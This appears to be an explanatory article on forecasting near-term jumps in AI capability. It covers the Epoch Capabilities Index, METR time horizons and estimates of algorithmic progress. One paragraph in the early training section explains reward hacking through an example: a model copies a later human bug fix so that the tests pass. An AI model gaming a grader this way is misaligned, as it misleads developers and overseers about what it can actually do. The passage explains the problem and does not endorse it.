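# Algorithms, reinforcement learning environments and data spending as causes of near-term jumps in AI capability

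## Capability jumps, and how progress in AI is measured

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the existing trend predicted for that date. Forecasters disagree about whether one is coming in the next year or two and about what would cause it. The disagreement is partly about how developers train AI models and partly about measurement, since distinguishing a jump from ordinary progress requires a scale and a trend line.

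### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Today they are mostly large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets those weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions.

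Several later stages, together called post-training, deal with that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of good answers and train it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks without example answers to imitate, a program or judge scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, trace the present wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs had already used RL to fit models to human preferences, but people in the industry tend to treat that as separate. The stages overlap because developers reuse successful RL attempts as examples for supervised training.

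Suppose a model has to fix a bug that makes a test fail in a code repository, the folder that holds a program's files and their history. The RL environment is the simulated setting in which the model works, here a copy of the repository, an operating system, and tools for opening files, editing them and running code. The task is an instruction to fix the bug so that the tests pass. It comes with a grader, in this case a script that runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. A rollout is one complete attempt, from opening the first file to submitting the fix. Barber and Denain found no standard line between "environment" and "task". A coding environment often holds a single task, while an imitation of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds.

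The model learns by comparing its rollouts. Suppose it makes eight rollouts at the bug and two of them pass, for an average score of 0.25. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts that average from each rollout's score, which gives +0.75 for the passing rollouts and −0.25 for the failing ones (before some rescaling). Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the passing rollouts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. If the task is so easy that all eight pass, or so hard that all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

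A model being trained to fix a bug could look up a later version of the repository, in which human programmers had already fixed it, and copy their work. The tests would pass, so the grader would give the rollout full marks, and training would reinforce the copying. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment.

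### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Using more of it has long been the main way to get a more capable model. But better methods or better data can achieve the same capability with less compute, and Epoch AI defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Algorithmic progress is the part of software progress that comes from better architectures, optimisers and training methods rather than better data. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which is unfortunate because how much of the gain comes from data is disputed.

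Effective compute combines the two routes to a better model:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a lab trains its next model with 3 times the compute of its last one, using improved methods that need only a quarter as many operations to reach the same performance. The new model has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute of the last one, so it should perform about as well as a model trained with the old methods on 12 times as many operations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same product, with Anthropic's term "compute multipliers" for the innovations that produce efficiency gains like the factor of 4 here.

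Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so it makes sense to divide the credit using logarithms too. In base 10, the factor of 3 contributes 0.48 and software's factor of 4 contributes 0.60, out of a total of 1.08. Software would get a little over half the credit for this imaginary model.

Real cases are harder because nobody observes the 4-fold gain directly. Researchers have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed, usually from a handful of models whose training compute is itself partly guesswork, and the published yearly estimates differ enormously. The formula also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, but some changes to training, called scale-dependent improvements, help more as compute grows. A change like this may give a 4-fold gain in one training run and a smaller gain in a smaller run. How much of the progress to credit to software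 rather than compute is then partly a matter of convention, because the lab needed the larger run to get the larger gain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Researchers mostly measure what the model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Early models all score near zero on it, and a few years or sometimes months later, the best models all score near the top. In both cases, researchers can't use the scores to tell which models are better.

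The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method, which rests on one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, the equation predicts 50% for GPT-4 and about 74% for GPT-5.

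Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared on the same scale if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The zero point is arbitrary (they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and now easy benchmark), and the published ECI uses rescaled numbers. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time, or break in that trend, is a result rather than an assumption of the method.

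An obvious weakness of the index is that it reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues concede that capability is not really one quantity, and their residuals support this. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. If a lab made a huge advance in one skill, its index might rise only modestly. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. Finally, the meaning of the units depends on the fitted curve, so a one-point gain at the top of the scale may not be the same improvement as a one-point gain lower down.

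Benchmarks also don't measure every capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of the ECI.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture: human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no usable human time, it substitutes an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation:

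chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For a model with h of two hours and β of 1, the curve predicts success on 67% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at two hours and 33% at four. Its 80% time horizon would be 30 minutes.

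People often misread the number as how long an AI system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against treating a two-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-hour job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have self-contained instructions and results that a program can check. The people METR timed had no prior context for the tasks, so they were more like new contractors than people who know the code. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

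A more pressing problem is that the newest models have reached the limit of what the task set can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the expanded January 2026 version, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had actual human times for just 5 of those. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as "now nearly saturated". Since May, METR's results page has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Near that limit, small choices can change an estimate greatly. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7 when METR removed the few tasks that are public.

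The speed of progress seems to be measured more reliably than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Neither figure shows whether these were the right tasks to measure.

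METR has since tried to raise the ceiling with its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

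In the meantime, some forecasters have filled the gap by converting ECI scores into time horizons. This has some basis, since Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference was to be expected, because real research tasks are messier than METR's, but one this large is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office.

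### Why fast progress is not the same as a jump

Suppose the time horizon of the best models is now 2 hours and has been doubling every four months. If the trend continues, it will reach 16 hours in a year. That eightfold gain would be very fast and would change what people can use these systems for, but it would not be a jump, because it follows the existing trend. A horizon of 64 hours would be a jump, because it would put the models two doublings, or eight months, ahead of the trend. In an intermediate case, the doubling time shortens to three months and the horizon reaches 32 hours by the end of the year. Capability then gradually rises above the old trend, even if no single release stands out.

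Events in 2025 illustrate the difference between fast progress and a jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding RL would produce very rapid progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 was released that month with a horizon of a little over 2 hours. ryan_greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but with no very large jumps.

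Measurement error also makes jumps hard to identify. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high. If time horizons double every four months, that margin equals nearly five months of progress, so a single model a few months ahead of the trend line is weak evidence of a jump.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A fairly ordinary improvement in the easier range could therefore look like a jump. A claimed jump is more believable when it appears on several measures and persists over several releases.

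A predicted jump in AI capability also needs a cause, preferably one that was not already driving the trend. Some people expect better training algorithms to give labs much more capability from each unit of compute. Others expect reinforcement learning (RL) environments that are more varied and harder to cheat, which would let labs put far more compute into RL before the returns run out. A third proposal is that heavy spending on data, whether written by experts or generated by other models, will give models skills they learn poorly from ordinary text. Some researchers disagree with all three proposals, arguing that growing compute causes most of the progress and that much of what looks like better software helps only because training runs keep getting bigger. Others accept that the advances are real but think they are already part of the trend, because labs have been finding similar improvements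 for years and need to keep finding them to sustain it.

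## The view that better algorithms are driving rapid progress

The argument that better algorithms cause jumps in AI capability rests on the claim that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen several-fold every year. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab could match this year's best model next year with a tenth of the compute.

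Adding compute is slow because labs have to buy chips and find power for them, but a better method can run on hardware a lab already has. In Ho and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.39 points of capability, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year. By a rough calculation, a single discovery that increased effective compute tenfold, on top of the usual improvements, would put models about eight months ahead of the trend.

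The rate of such gains is much less clear. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Some estimates measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. Researchers can observe this directly, since both models exist. Other estimates are of frontier progress, which is how much the best models would improve if methods got better but compute stayed fixed. Nobody can observe this, because it depends on training runs that labs don't do, such as one with today's largest compute budget and the methods of two years ago.

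Catching up to the frontier is probably easier than extending it. A lab can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, to get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation does little to extend the frontier. Labs that are catching up also know that the level they are aiming for is possible, because another lab has already reached it.

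*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed and fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. Yet greater compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models.

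Catch-up progress matters most for who can build a given system. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for this progress and concludes that regulators who monitor only training runs above some amount of compute will have to keep lowering that threshold as dangerous models take less compute to train. A jump in the best models' capabilities would have to come from frontier progress, so a catch-up rate of 60 times a year is weaker evidence for such a jump than it seems.

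### Drawing lines and fitting equations

The simpler way to estimate software progress is to draw lines on a graph. A researcher chooses a capability level, then finds the first model that reached it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' training compute, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates and fits a line through the points. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls each year. The researcher repeats this for other capability levels and takes the median or average of the slopes.

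Aaron Scher used the method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³, or 11 times less. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of 11^(12/7.5), or about 46, in a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it produced about seven times as much text on the same tests. The extra compute needed to run it therefore offsets part of the saving in training.

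The other approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used this one:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of its software. They estimated k from families of models that one lab trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Within such a family b is constant, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. With k in hand, they could calculate b for every other model by subtraction. If b rises by Δb in a year, then

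yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb / k)

Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that rise by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 5.9, which Ho and colleagues round to a factor of 6 a year. Even with no growth in compute, better software would have added about 0.3 points of capability a year, a little over half the actual trend. By their conversion, this gain would triple the time horizon every year.

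Software progress in this calculation is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The remainder therefore includes any error in the estimated effect of compute.

### The main estimates

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Epoch AI and its collaborators gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central figure but an interval of 1.5 to 64 times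 a year. The study covers only pretraining, and its data stop before the first reasoning models, which learn through RL to reason about a problem before they answer.

The 2025 estimate of 6 times a year uses more recent models and a broader measure of capability, but it depends a good deal on the method. Ho and colleagues got a median of about 10 times a year by drawing lines through the models that used the least compute at each capability level, with individual lines ranging from 2 to 400. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave about 20, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40, but it can't reliably separate the effects of compute and better algorithms because labs increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time. Estimating k from all models together, rather than within families, gave only 2.7 to 3.5. That is probably too low, because the newer models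 also had better software, and some of the software's effect is counted as an effect of compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon instead of a capability score. Their model has the same structure, with growth measured in logarithms:

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

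Here γ plays the same role as k above. They estimated it from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where a single slope fitted 30 measurements well (R² = 0.91). They then used γ and the growth rates of time horizons and compute to solve for the remaining term, which came to about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI lists this estimate as 3, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. Many of the time horizons in the fit were converted from benchmark scores, and the direct tests of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones.

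Scher's estimate is the highest. He drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages 10 benchmarks. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold a year. In a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, it fell about 60-fold. Both figures are for catch-up progress and include gains from post-training. According to MIRI's summary, after considering the other evidence he expected about a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

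Progress can also be measured by price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived prices from April 2024 onwards with the amount of text each model processed and produced on a benchmark. This gives the cost of completing the whole test, which is a fairer measure than price per word because reasoning models use so many words. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

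Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host and which probably sell for little more than they cost to run, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was by a factor of about 3 a year. The raw price decline also varied with model quality. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 for the lowest.

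| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given skill at predicting text | About 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score | About 6× (other methods: 2.7–20×) | 2–50× across model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given time horizon | About 3.5× | 2–40× |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress in training compute | 16–60× | 2–200× (Scher's overall view) |
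| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute for running a model at a given benchmark score | About 3× | 1.5–7× (on GPQA Diamond) |

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at about 3x a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his guess alongside the figures from pretraining and prices. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the pretraining and price estimates aren't a check on each other, because cheaper training is different from cheaper use. A lab can train a small model for much longer than usual, which raises the training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. That would appear as progress in the price data and as the reverse in the training data.

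### An old budget and a new method

Comparing two OpenAI models avoids much of the statistics. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in 2025. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the older kind of model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result implies that training efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year.

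Over five years, 2 times a year compounds to about 30-fold and 5 times a year to about 3,000-fold, so even this tidy example leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about 100. The gain may look too small because the older models on the curve improved in software as well as in compute. It could also look too large if gpt-oss-20b learned from the output of larger models, since its total leaves out their training compute. The example makes it hard to believe that software has barely improved, but it is less useful for deciding between 3 times a year and 10.

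Reasoning models are the best evidence that one new method can cause a sudden jump in capability. In August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated that a model without reasoning training would have needed about ten times the training compute to match early reasoning models on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, describes the improvement as being as big as the Transformer's on at least some benchmarks.

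This is a strong claim, because almost all of today's language models use the Transformer network design. It roughly fits the 2024 study, which estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of algorithmic progress. At that study's rate, two years of progress equals a factor of seven or eight.

Reasoning models are close to the ideal precedent for someone expecting a jump, because labs changed how they trained models and got a gain that would otherwise have required far more compute. But the questions in GPQA and MATH have definite right answers, and a 10-fold gain on them need not mean a 10-fold gain at writing or managing a project. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so counting only training compute overstates their efficiency for anyone who pays for both.

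Labs would also need a discovery of this size every year, or many smaller ones, to sustain gains of 10 times a year. They may find them. Rough calculations by Davidson and colleagues in 2023, which Epoch AI lists beside Ho and Berg's result, put the gain from most individual post-training techniques at 5 to 30 times. But those gains may overlap, so multiplying them together would probably exaggerate their combined effect.

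### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Data is scarcer than the number of published models suggests, because a model is only useful if it has a release date, a capability score and a decent estimate of its training compute, and the leading labs rarely publish their training compute. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues takes k from just 12 Llama models. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it have a large effect. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 implies a yearly gain of 4.5 times, while a k of 0.12 implies 12 times. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, and the final estimates from the two families were 4 and 20 times a year, respectively. Ho's team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

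Drawing lines doesn't require k, but it can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency really improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold in a year, which isn't credible. The two companies had different methods all along, so a line between their models measures a difference between companies as if it were a change over time. In Scher's results, the line for a score of 45 falls about 30,000-fold a year. Taking the median of many lines limits the effect of a few absurd results, but it doesn't correct an error that affects most of the lines.

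One critic thought Scher's results had that sort of error. The critic argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were inefficient and reached high scores only because their developers used so much compute. When such a model is the first to reach a level, the starting point for measuring progress is far too high, and any competent successor makes progress look much faster than it was. Scher had noticed this problem himself, pointing out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with much less compute. The critic said it would be more informative to give one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

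Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. He also pointed to steep lines at levels where neither model appears. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but noted that removing just two points had changed the average a lot. The median is therefore the safer of Scher's two figures.

Scher and the critic disagreed less than it appears from their argument. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match a particular DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its training compute. Taking the same data at face value, the critic predicted about a thirteenth, but still thought such figures overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks.

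Ho admits that one of his papers, which estimates software progress by fitting an equation, treats software quality as depending only on the date, as if every lab had the same algorithms and data at a given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the method attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if smaller labs are more efficient. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, which Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

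After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and that two models from the same company could differ by a factor of more than 40. Their equation gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, which partly accounts for these differences. On this basis, the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3-fold a year. This estimate leaves out improvements that one company made during the period and kept to itself, so the leading labs may well have progressed faster.

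The biggest gap in the data is post-training. Labs publish very little about how much compute they use for it, and most of the compute figures in these studies cover only pretraining. The 2024 study leaves out post-training altogether, so it misses the gain from reasoning models. Studies that use recent benchmark scores capture the gain but usually omit the compute that produced it, which makes new models appear to have needed less compute than they did. The main yearly figure for post-training alone is Anthropic's, also 3 times. Multiplying 3 for pretraining by 3 for post-training gives 9, close to Ho's best guess, but Anthropic calls its figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

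Tuning to benchmarks seems to be a smaller problem. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that labs report in their own publications with scores from benchmarks they don't report. Scores from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 points higher, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Best guesses and newer figures

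Ho's figure of 10 times a year is a guess about all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He is more confident that the rate is "several times" a year than in any exact number, because quite different methods and individual comparisons all point that way. That seems fair, though whether the rate is nearer 3 or 10 depends largely on post-training, where the evidence is thinnest. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland found that estimates at fixed performance were usually 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, and settled on about 6.3 overall.

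Work since February 2026 has mostly reused older estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the figure of 6 times a year for gains from algorithms, but for the combined gain from better hardware, greater spending and better algorithms it uses 10 times a year, which it calls conservative. Ho's best guess is that software alone contributes 10 times a year.

The newest overall figure is lower still, at about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, got it by averaging four earlier estimates, so it contains no new measurement. It also leaves out the higher figures from Scher and from the ECI. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the estimate from prices, because the paper is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, and that depends on the compute needed to use models rather than to train them.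 The other three estimates, which share the remaining weight, come from the 2024 pretraining study, older work on image recognition and a set of training experiments.

The training experiments lower the average most because Tadepalli counted only the improvements from them that help equally at every scale, which come to about 1.1 times a year. Without that estimate, the average would be about 3 times a year. If 1.1 is right, nearly all of the measured efficiency gain appeared only because training runs kept getting bigger.

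## The view that growing compute explains most algorithmic gains

The main evidence that bigger training runs account for most of the measured efficiency gains comes from a team based largely at MIT, some of whom also worked on the price study. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made training language models so much more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 pretraining study, implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a statistical study of many models can't identify the inventions responsible. When Gundlach and colleagues looked for them one by one, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

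### Taking a modern model apart

They began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights) and swapped one part at a time for an older version, a method called ablation. After each swap they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text.

Most parts had little effect. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order improved it by a factor of 1.44, and replacing a much older optimiser with AdamW improved it by a factor of 1.67. The largest gain among these parts, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. Different learning rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

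The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the older LSTM design, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

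Some inventions are hard to test on tiny models, so the team relied on other people's results for those. They include better ways of splitting text into pieces, better selection of data, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Together they add less than another 10-fold gain.

A separate group had already found much the same. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three well-known improvements together gave about a 3.5-fold gain in tests on a model of about 165 million parameters. Josephson's group suspected that the big historical gains came from changes whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute.

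### How a steeper curve closes the gap

A scale-dependent improvement would look modest in all these tests and still be enormous in a frontier training run. To look for one, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer can compare every piece of a passage with the pieces before it. In both designs, loss falls with compute along a curve of this form:

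loss − floor = A × compute^(−α)

The floor, 1.9 here, is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. In the latest version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The effect of that small difference grows with compute. If a lab gives a Transformer 10 times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to match the improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, which makes it proportional to compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39.

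The measurements in the paper's first version give nearly the same answer. There the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage grew 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold, and log 4.1 / log 30 is about 0.42. Extending that line to 10²³ FLOP, another 10⁸-fold increase from the first point, gives

6.3 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

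The first version's published total for 2025 was 21,400-fold, and its trend line for training compute that year was close to 10²³ FLOP. The total includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Without that factor, it is about 10,700-fold, and the simple calculation gives a result roughly a third higher than that.

The agreement shows only that the arithmetic is right. In that first version, every LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the results are extrapolated to more than a million times the compute of any run the team had tested. If an architecture scaled slightly differently at 10²⁰ FLOP, the result would be wrong, and no small experiment could reveal the difference.

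Most of the other changes didn't alter the slope much. An early-style Transformer, with four later improvements removed, had an α of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the slope. So the claim is that only a very small number of inventions help more as scale increases, and that the many smaller refinements mostly don't.

### The Chinchilla correction

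The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to spend training compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (the pieces of text a model trains on), so a lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 an influential analysis by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger models and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts how their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because it was trained on four times as much data.

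The old rule wastes a larger share of compute at larger compute budgets. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, at 10²³ FLOP the old rule prescribes a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the corrected rule prescribes about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Switching to the corrected rule makes training about 7 times as efficient at that scale, but only about 1.2 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP.

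This may be why nobody found the error sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that discovering it required a series of expensive runs. The estimate of the gain from the correction assumes that developers had been following the old rule, but for many models, nobody outside the lab knows whether they had.

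### Old inventions that look like new progress

Gundlach and colleagues have lowered their estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 from 6,930-fold, in their ICML 2026 abstract, to 3,360-fold in the latest version, extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The shares credited to each source barely changed. The table shows them as shares of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
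|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes together account for 88%. The 2024 study attributed only about 20% of the gains to the Transformer, with the caveat that this might be too low if the Transformer had also made it easier to use large amounts of compute. The new total still leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, twice the gap in the earlier version.

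If this is right, much of what statisticians have recorded as a steady flow of new ideas is the growing benefit of two old ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody invented anything in between. A method that assumes a constant gain at every scale would still show a 10-fold improvement in algorithms. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2025 estimate. They acknowledge that better software might instead raise k, the benefit from extra compute, but leave the question to later work.

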